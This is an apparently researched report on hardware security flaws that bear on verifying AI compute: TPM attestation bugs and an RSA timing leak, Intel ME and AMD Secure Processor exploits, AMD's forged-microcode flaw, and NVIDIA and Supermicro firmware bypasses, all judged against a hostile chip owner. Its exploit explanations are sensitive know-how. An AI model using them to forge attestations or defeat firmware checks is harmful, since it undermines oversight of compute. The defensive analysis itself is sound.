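For ECDAA, the verifier has to use TPM2_CertifyCreation, which is immune to the flaw. This command certifies that the TPM created a key, and it requires valid data from when the key was created. The TPM authenticates those data with a ticket, using a secret that never leaves the TPM, so an attacker who made a key on another computer has no such ticket. However, the host must have kept the creation data, and many existing systems may not have done so.

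For CAs that cannot replace TPM2_ActivateCredential, the errata add a second way to build the challenge. The keys that protect the CA's secret depend partly on a text label, which has always been "IDENTITY". A corrected TPM tries that label first and then "IDENTITY2". If the EK certificate shows that the TPM left the factory with affected firmware, the CA uses "IDENTITY2". Old firmware derives the wrong keys and cannot open the challenge, so a correct answer shows that the TPM has the fix.

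The host's software needs no change, but an unpatched TPM cannot get a certificate this way. The label covers only this bug, and the Trusted Computing Group does not expect to keep it in future versions of the standard.

These checks don't repair certificates that a CA has already issued. To decide whether to revoke one, the CA can run the HMAC protocol on the existing AK, without asking the TPM to create a new key. All of the checks work only if the TPM alone can decrypt what a verifier encrypts to its EK, and the other flaw casts doubt on that.

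### CVE-2026-6727: a timing leak in RSA decryption

Many EKs are RSA keys, which a TPM uses with a padding scheme called OAEP. Before encryption, the sender mixes the secret with random data and puts a zero byte in front. After decryption, the TPM checks the zero byte and the rest of the padding, and rejects the message if either is wrong.

The reference code checked the leading byte first and stopped immediately if it was not zero. It did more work if the byte was zero, so an attacker could tell the two cases apart by measuring the response time. Using a method James Manger published in 2001, an attacker can send the TPM altered versions of an encrypted message and use each response to narrow the range of possible plaintexts. This reveals the original plaintext but not the private key.

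The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) again lists all revisions up to v184 as affected. An attacker with administrator rights can recover the secret in a CA's challenge and obtain a certificate for a false AK, as with CVE-2026-6726. The attacker can also read private keys encrypted for import into the TPM.

That last ability undermines the repairs for CVE-2026-6726. In the HMAC protocol, the verifier sends its HMAC key encrypted to the EK. If the EK is an RSA key and the TPM has the timing leak, an attacker could recover the HMAC key and use it to write any statement, with two different names and the latest firmware version. A challenge with the "IDENTITY2" label has the same weakness, because the attacker could recover the secret without the new firmware. A verifier that fixes only one of the two problems may still accept a false key.

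The attack needs about one observed decryption per bit of padded plaintext, so a verifier can try to make it too slow. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a TPM that takes 100 milliseconds for each operation with a 2,048-bit RSA key, and a verifier that allows 100 seconds for the reply:

100 seconds ÷ 0.1 seconds = 1,000 operations, or about 1,000 bits

1,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 49%

The attacker runs out of time with more than a thousand bits still unknown, far too many to guess. An honest TPM needs only one decryption and has plenty of time. Without a deadline, the attacker would need about 205 seconds.

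To allow more time for a response, a verifier can send several challenges at once. A TPM normally handles one operation at a time, so answering five challenges would take the attacker about 1,024 seconds and an honest TPM about half a second.

The verifier has to set its deadline by the fastest affected TPM that it accepts, so it needs to know how fast those TPMs are. If a TPM took 10 milliseconds per operation, the same 100 seconds would allow 10,000 operations, nearly five times what the attack needs. A deadline also doesn't protect an encrypted private key that the attacker has recorded, because the attacker can work on it for as long as necessary.

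The published patch moves the check of the leading byte to the end and replaces a comparison whose duration depended on the data. The errata say the patch "significantly reduces (but does not totally eliminate)" the leak. They recommend leaving RSA decryption to a cryptographic library, whose developers are usually more careful about timing. Normal builds of libtpms already used OpenSSL for this and were not vulnerable.

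Verifiers can most reliably avoid this flaw by rejecting RSA EKs and using elliptic-curve EKs, which it does not affect. The standard for PC TPMs has required support for elliptic curves since 2015 and certificates for elliptic-curve EKs since 2020. An older TPM may have an elliptic-curve EK but no certificate for it. The verifier can use the RSA EK once to authenticate that key, but it then has to assume that nobody exploited the leak at that moment. A company's IT department can do this safely for its own laptops. If the machine's owner is hostile, it would have to be done before delivery, because the owner could exploit the leak afterwards.

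Version 185 of the TPM standard introduced post-quantum algorithms that will replace elliptic curves. Elliptic-curve code also does not always run in constant time. In 2019, Daniel Moghimi and colleagues reported in TPM-Fail that the signing time of Intel's firmware TPM and a STMicroelectronics chip varied slightly with a secret number. They computed 256-bit private signing keys from many such timings, which took between 4 and 20 minutes on the Intel TPM. The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria security certificate.

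An attacker may not need access to the TPM. In 2017 Matus Nemec and colleagues described ROCA, a flaw in an Infineon library that many chips, including TPMs, used to generate RSA keys. The library chose prime numbers with a hidden structure, so an attacker could calculate a private key from the public key alone. For 2,048-bit keys this was expensive but practical. New firmware stopped the chips from making weak keys but could not fix existing ones, so owners had to replace those keys.

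The 2026 timing leak is milder in this respect, since the EK stays secret and can remain in use after the update. But the Trusted Computing Group strongly recommends revoking all AKs and issuing new certificates after the update, because any of the old certificates could be false.

### Proving that a TPM has the fix

Before relying on the fix, a verifier must confirm that the TPM installed it. In some organisations, trusted staff update each machine in person. Elsewhere the update runs over the network, and the verifier depends on the host's software to install it and report the result accurately. A hostile owner controls that software and can make it report an update that never happened.

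The EK certificate records the firmware version at the factory, so it does not show whether the TPM's current firmware is faulty. Every attestation includes the current version, but the running firmware fills in that field, so the verifier has to rely on firmware that may be faulty.

An attacker who exploits only CVE-2026-6726 can invent an AK and sign any version number with it, but cannot change what the real firmware reports. The HMAC protocol therefore still gives the verifier a reliable firmware version, because the verifier's key is inside the TPM. In a shorter variant, the TPM certifies the HMAC key using that same key, so the verifier can check the version without an AK. The reported version is no longer reliable if the attacker can read the HMAC key through the timing leak or run code inside the TPM. Code execution is the worst case for the 2023 memory errors, and could let the attacker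 report any version.

Firmware-limited keys avoid the problem by having a lower layer certify the firmware version. A small bootloader checks and starts the TPM's main firmware, which handles commands, and the TPM ties certain keys to the firmware version, much as DICE does. If the firmware changes, the TPM automatically gets a new firmware-limited EK, and the bootloader signs a certificate for it that includes the version.

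A vulnerable version can still misreport its version number in an attestation, but it cannot use the EK that belongs to the corrected version. The verifier reads the version from the certificate, so it does not have to trust the main firmware to report it. An attacker who has a firmware-limited EK leaked from the old version also cannot use it to impersonate the new one, whereas an ordinary EK survives an update.

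Security now depends on the bootloader, and a bug there would defeat the scheme. But the bootloader is much smaller than the main firmware and does not process the host's TPM commands, so it should give an attacker far fewer opportunities.

Few TPMs in use are likely to have the feature. The Trusted Computing Group's 2025 guidance says it was introduced in version 1.83 of the standard, published in March 2024, while its 2026 guidance says version 184, from March 2025. Either way, the feature is optional, and a firmware update may not be able to add it to an older chip whose bootloader cannot issue certificates.

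An owner might also install the fix, obtain a certificate and then put the old firmware back. TPMs vary in their protection against this. The AK is still genuine after a rollback, but a TPM with CVE-2026-6726 could use it to sign a false statement about another key. A firmware-limited EK would reveal the older version at the next check. For mixed collections of TPMs, the Trusted Computing Group advises verifiers to assume that rollback is possible and to repeat the check as often as practical.

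## Flaws in the Intel Management Engine and the AMD Platform Security Processor

In many PCs and some servers, the TPM is a program running on a small security processor that Intel or AMD builds into its chips. Intel's is the Management Engine (ME), which its newer documents call the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME). AMD's is the Platform Security Processor, now called the AMD Secure Processor. An attacker who controls this processor also controls the TPM, even if the TPM code has no bugs.

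Both processors start before the main CPU and keep running beneath it. Intel's is part of the chipset, the chip that connects the CPU to most other devices. Its main purpose is to initialise the machine and start the CPU, according to the security company Positive Technologies in *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer, or Running Unsigned Code* (2017), and it can reach almost all the data on the machine. According to Intel (2020), the CSME also authenticates the boot firmware, loads firmware into other parts of the chipset, controls the chipset's debug port and, on servers, can manage power and report power data.

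AMD's Platform Security Processor is an Arm core on the same chip as the CPU. It checks the boot firmware and runs the firmware for Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), AMD's confidential computing technology. The operating system cannot inspect the private memory of this processor or of the Intel Management Engine, so software on the main CPU cannot reliably detect an intruder in either one.

### Closed firmware and the number of known flaws

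Neither Intel nor AMD publishes the full source code, so outsiders mostly have to work from the binary files. For years, this was hard even for specialists. Early versions of the ME used an unfamiliar instruction set. Version 11 switched to the common x86 instruction set, but Intel compressed its program modules with secret tables. Positive Technologies worked out those tables and could then examine the code with ordinary tools. Linux distributors have no better access than other outsiders. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56161* says that Red Hat has "very limited to no visibility" into the binary firmware it passes on to customers.

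Before that work, the public knew of three vulnerabilities in the ME's 17-year history, only one of which let an attacker run code inside it. Intel's November 2017 advisory lists eight CVEs, and its May 2019 advisory lists 13. The numbers rose because of closer scrutiny, not because the firmware had suddenly become worse. Outsiders reported three of the eight flaws in 2017, and Intel found the rest in a review prompted by outside reports. According to Intel (2019), its employees found 11 of the 13 flaws in the 2019 advisory. Intel did not check ME versions 3 to 10 for those 13 flaws because it no longer supported them, so those versions may be vulnerable even though the advisory does not list them.

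Counts of AMD's notices are just as hard to interpret. AMD's index of notices, *Security is a Priority*, separates bulletins, which usually cover new CVE numbers, from briefs, which may describe research that AMD believes does not affect its products. One CVE number can appear in several bulletins. An August 2025 bulletin on physical attacks that bypass the Secure Processor's boot-ROM checks has no CVE number, so a CVE count would omit one of the entries most relevant to attacks by a hostile owner.

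### Intel's remote login check

Active Management Technology (AMT) is an ME feature in business PCs that lets an administrator control a machine over the network, even when it is switched off. At login, the server in the ME sends a challenge, and the client replies with a value computed from the challenge and the password. The server does the same computation and compares the results.

*Silent Bob is Silent* (2017), by Embedi, the company that found CVE-2017-5689, explains the error. When the server compared the client's reply with its own value, it used the length of the reply, instead of the length of its own value, as the number of characters to compare. The client therefore controlled how much the server checked, and an attacker could log in as the administrator without the password. The 2023 TPM overwrite also came from two lengths that the code did not reconcile, but CVE-2017-5689 is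 a logic bug because every memory access is valid.

Intel (2017) scores CVE-2017-5689, a privilege escalation flaw in its AMT service, 9.8 for machines with remote management switched on, where any network attacker could exploit it, and 8.4 where a local user would first have to switch remote management on. New firmware fixed the flaw. CERT-EU's *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service* reports that it affected Intel's manageable platforms from 2008 to 2017. The flaw was easy to find once people knew where to look, and SecurityWeek reported that the security company Tenable found it in less than a day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA records active exploitation, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2017-5689* (2017).

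Despite its high score, this is the least important flaw in the section for chip governance, because a hostile owner already has the administrator's password. Intel also says the flaw doesn't affect consumer PCs or servers that run its Server Platform Services firmware, the server counterpart of the ME firmware.

### Buffer overflows in the Management Engine

The flaws that Positive Technologies reported in June 2017 are more useful to an owner. An ME module that initialises the platform early in the boot process copied a configuration file from flash memory, whatever its size, into a fixed space on the stack, where a program keeps its temporary data. A file that was too large overwrote the data beyond that space. Intel signs virtually all the data that the ME uses, but it had not signed this file, so an attacker who could write to the flash could replace it. The researchers also found a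 way around the firmware's standard defence against stack overflows.

The researchers could then run their own code in the ME and open its debug port. That let them read the memory of every ME process and control about 50 devices inside the chipset that the main CPU can barely reach. They had also looked for a check-then-use race, in which the flash supplies good data for the signature check and different data afterwards, but found none because the ME checks the data again whenever it rereads it.

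Intel (2017) disclosed the flaws that November as INTEL-SA-00086. The company warned that an attacker could impersonate the ME, which would make its attestations invalid, or run code that neither the user nor the operating system could see. The affected products included the first Xeon Scalable server processors.

In its customer guidance, Intel explained that an attacker would need physical access to the flash chip if the computer maker had enabled the recommended write protection. Otherwise, control of the operating system's kernel was enough. One of the eight flaws, CVE-2017-5712, was exploitable over a network, but only with a valid administrator's credential. These requirements make attacks harder for outsiders, but a hostile owner already has the flash chip, control of the kernel and the credential.

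Repairing a machine required new ME firmware as well as new platform keys, which Intel supplied through separate software. Replacing the keys was a sensible precaution because an attacker who had run code in the ME might have copied the old ones.

Positive Technologies noticed that the fix could be undone, because the ROM code that starts the ME did not check the firmware's version. Someone with physical access could reinstall an old signed release and bring back the overflow. Intel later confirmed that this kind of downgrade was a known issue for every CSME version up to 11.x. It advised users to "maintain physical possession of their platform", which does not help a regulator whose concern is the person in possession.

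### A flaw in the Intel boot ROM

A hardware component called an IOMMU controls which other parts of the chipset can read or write the CSME's private memory. In chips with CVE-2019-0090, the IOMMU is off when the CSME comes out of reset, and the ROM code has to turn it on. For several hundred microseconds, another part of the chipset can access the memory while the ROM code is using it. Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies told TechTarget that the ROM turns on the IOMMU too late, after setting up the tables that control its own memory.

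An attacker first needs control of another component with direct access to that memory, such as the processor that handles a laptop's sensors. Positive Technologies gained such control on a test machine whose maker had not completed Intel's "End of Manufacturing" step, which locks the flash settings and makes the chip use its permanent fuses. Intel stresses these limited conditions and rates the flaw's severity at 7.1, with physical access required. But large cloud companies commission their own server designs, so a hostile owner could be the company responsible for completing that step.

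The possible consequences are much worse than the score suggests, because the ROM code handles the chip's most valuable secret. Intel generates a random 256-bit "chipset key" for each chip and stores it, encrypted, in fuses. At every start, the ROM code decrypts it and derives other keys from it:

derived key = HMAC(chipset key, fixed text for each purpose, firmware's security version)

The ROM code then erases the chipset key before it starts any replaceable firmware. This normally lets Intel recover from a firmware bug. If an attacker steals the CSME's attestation key, Intel can issue a new one that only firmware with a higher security version can receive, because older firmware cannot derive the key required.

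An attacker who controls the ROM code could get the chipset key itself and derive the collection key for any version, including versions Intel has not yet released. Intel accepts that it can no longer perform this recovery securely if someone compromises the ROM. The exposed keys may include the endorsement key (EK) of Intel's firmware TPM, which is enough to impersonate that TPM on another computer. Intel also warns that on servers with its Node Manager, neither the power data nor the enforcement of power limits would be reliable, which matters for any scheme that would use power readings as usage records.

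The damage might extend beyond one chip. *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (jake, 2020), a post on the Linux news site LWN, quotes Positive Technologies' warning that a single hardware key encrypts the chipset keys of a whole generation. The company considered the danger to attestation limited for the time being, because an attacker would still have to extract that key.

Intel fixed the flaw in newer chips by having the guard on from the start. Intel can't change the ROM in older chips, so it released firmware that blocks the known routes to the memory, for example by cutting off other components before the CSME resets. A later update, for CVE-2020-0566, closed another route through a USB debug connection on two low-power platforms.

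These workarounds depend on the firmware staying up to date, but on some chips an owner can restore an older version. Intel lists no hardware protection against rollback for the chipset in Purley, its platform for the first Xeon Scalable servers. The owner of such a server could physically restore firmware from before the 2017 fixes, and Intel names this as the exception to its claim that the latest firmware stops known attacks. Anyone assessing those machines therefore has to consider the ROM flaw and the old overflows together. Whitley and Eagle Stream, two later Xeon platforms, have the corrected hardware.

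A separate TPM chip reduces the exposure. Intel says the flaw does not affect TXT, its measured-launch technology, when TXT uses one. It also says that its SGX enclaves lose only a secure clock and counter on client PCs.

### The CTS Labs disclosures about AMD

In March 2018 an Israeli company, CTS Labs, announced 13 flaws in AMD products under four names. Qualys (2018) gives the causes from the CVE entries:

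| Name | Cause | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Masterkey | Weak enforcement of the check on boot firmware | EPYC, Ryzen |
| Ryzenfall | Weak access control for the Secure Processor | Ryzen |
| Fallout | Weak access control for protected memory | EPYC |
| Chimera | A backdoor in the chipset | Ryzen |

Masterkey is the flaw that most concerns attestation. An attacker installs altered boot firmware, which the Secure Processor fails to reject, and can then disable features such as the firmware TPM and SEV. According to AnandTech's *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice*, CTS Labs had exploited two of the three Masterkey variants on EPYC and Ryzen but had not attempted the third.

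The way CTS Labs published the flaws drew more attention than the flaws themselves. It gave AMD less than 24 hours' notice, which AMD complained about in a statement included in TechPowerUp's *Initial AMD Technical Assessment of CTS Labs Research* (2018). Notebookcheck pointed out that CTS Labs' website disclosed a possible "economic interest" in the companies it reported on, so the firm might have profited from a fall in AMD's share price. That is a reason to distrust its description of the severity, but Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirmed that the demonstration code worked on the hardware Trail of Bits tested. Trail of Bits had reviewed the findings before they were published and advised CTS Labs to report them through a coordination centre.

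AMD acknowledged the flaws, said they did not come from the design of its Zen CPU cores, and planned to release fixes within weeks. CTS-Labs replied that several fixes would take months and that AMD had given no date for a Chimera fix. AMD also emphasised that an attacker would need administrator rights. That was a fair point about the risk to ordinary customers, but the requirement does not protect against a hostile owner, who could change the boot firmware at leisure.

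### AMD's microcode signatures

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a CPU that defines how it carries out more complex operations. Manufacturers fix CPU bugs with microcode updates, and the CPU is supposed to accept only updates that the manufacturer has signed. Google researchers found that AMD's signature check accepted forged updates, a flaw known as EntrySign. One of its CVEs, CVE-2024-56161, covers the effect on SEV.

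A manufacturer signs a short digest of an update instead of the whole file. This is safe only if nobody can make a different file with the same digest, which cryptographic hash functions are designed to prevent. TechSpot explains that AMD instead used AES-CMAC, a message authentication code. Such a code detects changes made by people who don't have its key, but someone with the key can construct a different message with the same code. AMD's original signature is then valid for the altered update.

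Every CPU contains that key because it needs the key to check updates. A post in the archive of Openwall (2025), a security mailing list, quotes Google's account of this root cause. The key was an example from a public standard by NIST, the US standards agency, and AMD used it from the first Zen generation to at least the fourth.

The example key is embarrassing, but a random key would have left the same weakness, since anyone who extracted it from one chip could have forged updates for every chip that shared it. In a reply on the same list, a contributor to Openwall suggests that AMD did not realise the key had to be secret, and notes that the Google team apparently had the key before recognising it.

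Under SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's confidential computing technology, a virtual machine can request a signed report from the Secure Processor. The report contains the platform's firmware versions and a measurement of the virtual machine's initial software.

With EntrySign, the host's administrator could load malicious microcode into the CPU running the virtual machine. AMD describes the result as a loss of confidentiality and integrity for the virtual machine. Even if the report's signature were genuine and its measurement correct, the verifier could no longer conclude that the software would run as written or that its secrets would stay confidential. An uncompromised GPU would not fix this in a server where trust in the GPU's report depends on the CPU's.

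AMD sent fixes for most EPYC servers to computer makers in December 2024, announced the flaw on 3 February 2025 and added Zen 5 to the list of affected products in April. The new microcode corrects the signature check. On some platforms, new SEV firmware also lets a verifier confirm the fix from the attestation report. The verifier should require an SNP firmware version of at least 0x18 for the EPYC 7003 series and 0x17 for the 9004 series.

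Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* warns that the SEV firmware in its package supports attestation but does not fix EntrySign. The fix requires a BIOS update from the computer's maker, so a computer with the old BIOS remains vulnerable. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, Kollenda describes how researchers deliberately leave chips unpatched to study microcode that AMD had previously kept closed.

### Disclosures from 2025 and 2026

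Later flaws have reached the Secure Processor itself. In May 2026, AMD disclosed CVE-2025-61972, which researchers at ETH Zurich had reported (AMD, 2026). Some registers that control how parts of the chip communicate lacked the protection that should lock their settings. An administrator could use them to reach the chip's internal management network and possibly run code in the Secure Processor. This could be worse for attestation than EntrySign, because the Secure Processor signs the reports. The fix raises the minimum versions that a verifier should accept on the EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 series.

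On 11 August 2026 AMD published two more bulletins. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Safety Vulnerabilities* (2026), a customer notice from a German server maker, lists the first as "SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution" and says it affects the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series. The fixed firmware dates from November and December 2025, so owners who kept their firmware up to date had the fix months before AMD disclosed the flaw. AMD's May bulletin had already listed the same releases as fixes for other flaws, so a verifier that required them would have rejected the older firmware before August. But in the months before May, a hostile owner could have compared the old and new releases to look for the bugs.

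The second bulletin covers the forged-attestation flaws in AMD's firmware TPM. That TPM also had an overflow in its certificate-reading code in 2018 and, according to AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation*, inherited the 2025 out-of-bounds read. Among EPYC server processors, AMD lists only the small 4004 and 4005 series and some embedded models, so the large EPYC servers that usually host AI accelerators are not on the list. Some fixes came after the disclosure, including one for Ryzen AI 300 PCs that use Microsoft's Pluton as their TPM, which AMD dates to 19 August, eight days later.

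Intel's firmware TPM runs on the CSME. Intel issued a chipset firmware advisory about the same TPM flaws on the same day, according to the CERT Coordination Center's record.

### When a patch can restore trust

| Kind of flaw | Example | Can a patch restore trust? | Do device keys need replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable firmware | ME overflows, 2017 | Yes, if the chip refuses old firmware or the verifier can detect it | Yes, because an attacker may have copied them |
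| ROM | CVE-2019-0090 | Only against known routes of attack | Yes after an attack, but Intel cannot replace them securely |
| Cryptographic design | CVE-2024-56161 | Yes, if the verifier requires the fixed versions | AMD has not asked for it |

Firmware bugs are the most common and the easiest to recover from, provided that the update also replaces the keys. AMD's design partly automates this by deriving the key that signs SEV-SNP reports from both a secret in the chip and the firmware versions. A firmware update therefore produces a new signing key, much as it changes a firmware-limited endorsement key (EK) in a TPM. This helps only if the attacker has not obtained the secret from which the keys are derived.

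EntrySign was a design error that affected several generations of CPUs, but AMD could repair it by replacing the faulty check with an update. The keys that sign attestation reports are in the Secure Processor, not in the CPU cores that run the microcode. If AMD had made the same mistake in the check that protects the first firmware the Secure Processor runs, an attacker with forged firmware could have obtained those keys, and a patch would not have made them secret again.

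If a chip has a ROM flaw, a verifier must reject the whole chip generation or rely on a different component, such as a separate TPM. Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't help, because the attacker may control the code that enforces the requirement. Rejecting Purley servers causes fairly little disruption now that newer platforms have replaced them, but rejecting a current generation could disqualify every new server that a regulator had planned to monitor.

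## Firmware flaws in AI accelerators and AI servers

An AI server has security firmware outside the CPU as well. Each GPU has its own boot chain, and small management controllers on the boards can update firmware, read sensors and switch the power. Researchers have reverse-engineered Intel's and AMD's firmware and published the causes of the flaws they found. For NVIDIA's products, the public record of a firmware flaw is usually a sentence or two naming the affected part and the possible consequences.

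### The SROOT flaws in DGX Spark

In November 2025 NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in DGX Spark, a desktop "personal AI computer" with NVIDIA's GB10 chip (Vulners, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 缓冲区错误漏洞*). The most serious flaw, CVE-2025-33187, is in the SROOT component. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-33187 Detail*, an attacker with privileged access could get into protected areas of the chip and might then run code or read and alter data.

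The description gives no cause, and the German news report *Nvidia DGX Spark, NeMo*, from heise, notes that the method of attack is not described. The description doesn't explain SROOT either, but it is probably part of the machine's root of trust, since the name suggests a secure root and one of the other flaws involves an integrity check.

At least six of the 14 flaws are in SROOT. Their public descriptions are only slightly longer than the entries below. These entries draw on NVD, the vulnerability database GCVE, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33193* (2025) and an advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council.

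| CVE | Public description | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-33187 | Access to protected areas of the chip | Code execution, data disclosure and tampering |
| CVE-2025-33189 | Out-of-bounds write | Code execution, data tampering |
| CVE-2025-33193 | Improper validation of integrity | Data disclosure |
| CVE-2025-33198 and CVE-2025-33200 | Resource reuse | Data disclosure |
| CVE-2025-33199 | Incorrect control flow | Data tampering |

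The UAE council rates the flaws in the last two rows as low severity. That rating gives a verifier little reassurance, because "incorrect control flow" in a root of trust could mean either a harmless step out of order or a skipped signature check.

The severity scores are no more informative. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* gives CVE-2025-33187 a score of 9.3, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-33187* (2025) gives it 7.8. stack.watch's *Privileged SROOT Exploit in NVIDIA DGX Spark GB10 Enables Privilege Escalation* (2025) shows that the critical rating is based on an attacker with no privileges, although exploiting the flaw, as described, requires privileged access. Changing only the required privileges from none to high lowers the CVSS score from 9.3 to 8.2. That difference does not matter when the attacker is a hostile owner, who already has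 privileged access.

NVIDIA's own Offensive Security Research team found all 14 flaws, according to the company's published acknowledgements. The OTA0 update fixes them, and all earlier versions are vulnerable. Like Intel's counts, this count can't be used to rank NVIDIA against AMD, Google or Chinese chipmakers.

### The out-of-bounds write of August 2026

On 25 August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-47626, another flaw in DGX Spark. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes an out-of-bounds write in the "system firmware" that a privileged attacker could use to run code, and gives it a severity score of 8.2. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-47626* lists the affected product as versions before 1.110.13 of the UEFI firmware, which starts the operating system, so the flaw is probably a layer above SROOT.

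A second flaw from the same day, in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24262* (2026), has an identical description. The shared text doesn't show how the two differ or whether a fix for one would also cover the other. NVIDIA credits both, along with two related flaws, to Alex Matrosov, an outside researcher who had once worked at the company. The same acknowledgements list him as a member of NVIDIA's product security team for a flaw from 2021.

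Owners can also miss the bulletins. In *Security Bulletin*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user described finding a May 2026 notice about DGX Spark by chance and was surprised that nobody had mentioned it on the forum. NVIDIA replied that it does not automatically repost bulletins there.

### Flaws in data-centre products

The records for the SROOT and August 2026 flaws list only DGX Spark as affected. They don't show whether an H100 or a B300 has the same bugs, and outsiders can't check how much code the products share because the firmware is closed. It is safe to infer that NVIDIA shipped security firmware with ordinary memory-safety and logic bugs, which an internal team then found in a batch. It would be surprising if the much larger data-centre systems had no such bugs.

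CVE-2025-33242 affects a microcontroller in servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B300 GPUs. NVD's *CVE-2025-33242 Detail* (2026) places the flaw in the "CX8 MCU", probably the controller of NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network adapter. An attacker could modify "unsupported registries", presumably registers, to cause a denial of service or tamper with data.

The only clue to the cause is the weakness category that NVIDIA chose, "Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks". Such a lock stops software from changing a register after the firmware has set it. The category covers internal modes as well as debug modes, so the flaw may not involve a debug mode. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-33242* (2026) gives a score of 5.9 and lists versions up to 1.0 as affected, and Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists 1.4 as the fixed version. These records don't connect the controller to the keys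 that sign GPU attestations.

Another flaw is in the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a VBIOS misconfiguration that could let an attacker set "an unsafe debug access level" on servers with Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) shows that Blackwell servers are also affected. A GCVE entry (2025) describes the same problem in the LS10, a chip that connects GPUs to each other.

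NVIDIA lists only denial of service as a consequence, and the VBIOS flaw scores 4.2. But debug access can undermine everything else on a chip, so Caliptra includes the debug state when it derives its keys. The records don't describe what NVIDIA's unsafe level permits, so it is unclear whether it gives that much access. A cautious verifier would have to reject the affected versions without knowing whether that was necessary.

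### Supermicro's firmware update check

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's motherboard that lets an administrator control the machine remotely. On NVIDIA's newer systems, the GPU board has its own management controller. GCVE (2025) lists a flaw, CVE-2025-23337, that could let someone with administrator access to the BMC gain administrator access to the GPU board's controller on GB200, GB300 and B300 systems.

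Supermicro makes many of the servers that house AI accelerators. In January 2025 it released patches for three flaws in its BMC firmware, all found by NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team. Two were buffer overflows. The third, CVE-2024-10237, was a logic bug in how the BMC checks new firmware, and it took Supermicro a year to fix properly.

According to *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), the BMC checks a new image by hashing its signed parts and verifying Supermicro's signature on the result. It reads a table inside the image to find out which parts are signed, so whoever supplies the image also supplies the list of what to check. An attacker could keep the genuine content in an unused part of the image, point the table to it, and put other code where the BMC would run it. The signature would still be valid because the hash would cover the genuine content, which the BMC never executes.

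Ivanov's company, Binarly, then bypassed Supermicro's repairs twice.

| Disclosed | Flaw | Why the check failed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | The code trusted the image's own table |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | The first fix restricted the table's entries, but the code still accepted a substitute table |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | Other products had the same error with a different kind of table |
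| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | The second fix checked the table's position, but Supermicro had removed the earlier restrictions |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | The code required the signature to cover the table, but accepted cover for a tiny part of it |

Each earlier repair blocked the demonstration Binarly had sent but left the cause in place. The January 2026 patches fix the cause on one of the two motherboards Ivanov studied by ensuring that the BMC reads the same table that the signature covers. On the other, the new code permits so few table entries that an attacker can no longer leave anything important out of the hash. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) considers the flaws fixed but has two reservations.

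Supermicro kept the same signing keys, so the old, vulnerable images still have valid signatures. The new code rejects them only because their layout differs from the current one. On the second motherboard, the new check also runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, while the old one ran in a protected environment. Someone with full control of that operating system might be able to skip the new check.

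CVE-2025-6198 let Binarly bypass the root-of-trust feature on that second motherboard. Binarly's altered operating system kernel ran because the BMC verifies only the bootloader at start-up. Binarly had earlier found that parts of the boot process accepted test keys, and Supermicro had replied that another check used the production keys. The new flaw showed that a check on the image could also fail.

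The Hacker News (2025) gives scores of 6.6 and 6.4 for the two September flaws. An attacker needs administrative access to the BMC. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* describes a scenario in which someone tricks an administrator into installing the image, but a hostile owner would not need to trick anyone.

The damage to GPU attestation should be limited, because NVIDIA's confidential computing already treats the BMC as hostile. The risk would be much greater for a regulator who relied on power readings, hardware inventories or logs from the BMC, since the owner could falsify any of them. Ivanov does not list which GPU servers share the faulty code.

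### What outsiders could establish about GPU confidential computing

Outside researchers have scrutinized NVIDIA's confidential computing more than the rest of its security firmware, but they could not read the firmware inside the GPU. It is unclear which of the GPU's security processors performs attestation. NVIDIA attributed it to the FSP in a talk but to SEC2 in its patents. The difference would matter to a verifier if NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in only one of them, though Gu and colleagues argue that it does not affect security because both are trusted.

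In confidential mode, a firewall should hide the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested this from outside by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window of an H100 in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, with the mode off and then on. Turning it on cut the share of reads that returned a value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, and nearly all the other reads then returned zero. This is good evidence that the firewall blocks reading, but the scan did not test writing. The purpose of most of the 1,042 fields is unknown, and the researchers called on NVIDIA to explain them.

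They also examined six data paths between the CPU and the GPU. Besides the exposed call queue, they found that a host could tamper with the signal to the driver that the GPU has finished erasing memory, although the GPU checks a signature on the erase commands. Nothing they found would let an owner forge an attestation. They reached no verdict on CUDA, the software layer that carries the customer's data and model weights, because the relevant code is closed. Their platform also limited them to one GPU at a time.

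Large AI models need many GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not protect its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs, and that Blackwell adds encryption for both. On a B300 system, a customer can check the CPU's evidence and each GPU's mode but, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), cannot yet get attested evidence of the software that manages the switches between GPUs, or of the switches' routing tables. A regulator with the same evidence could learn that each chip is genuine but not how the owner has connected them, which matters if a rule depends on the size of a cluster.

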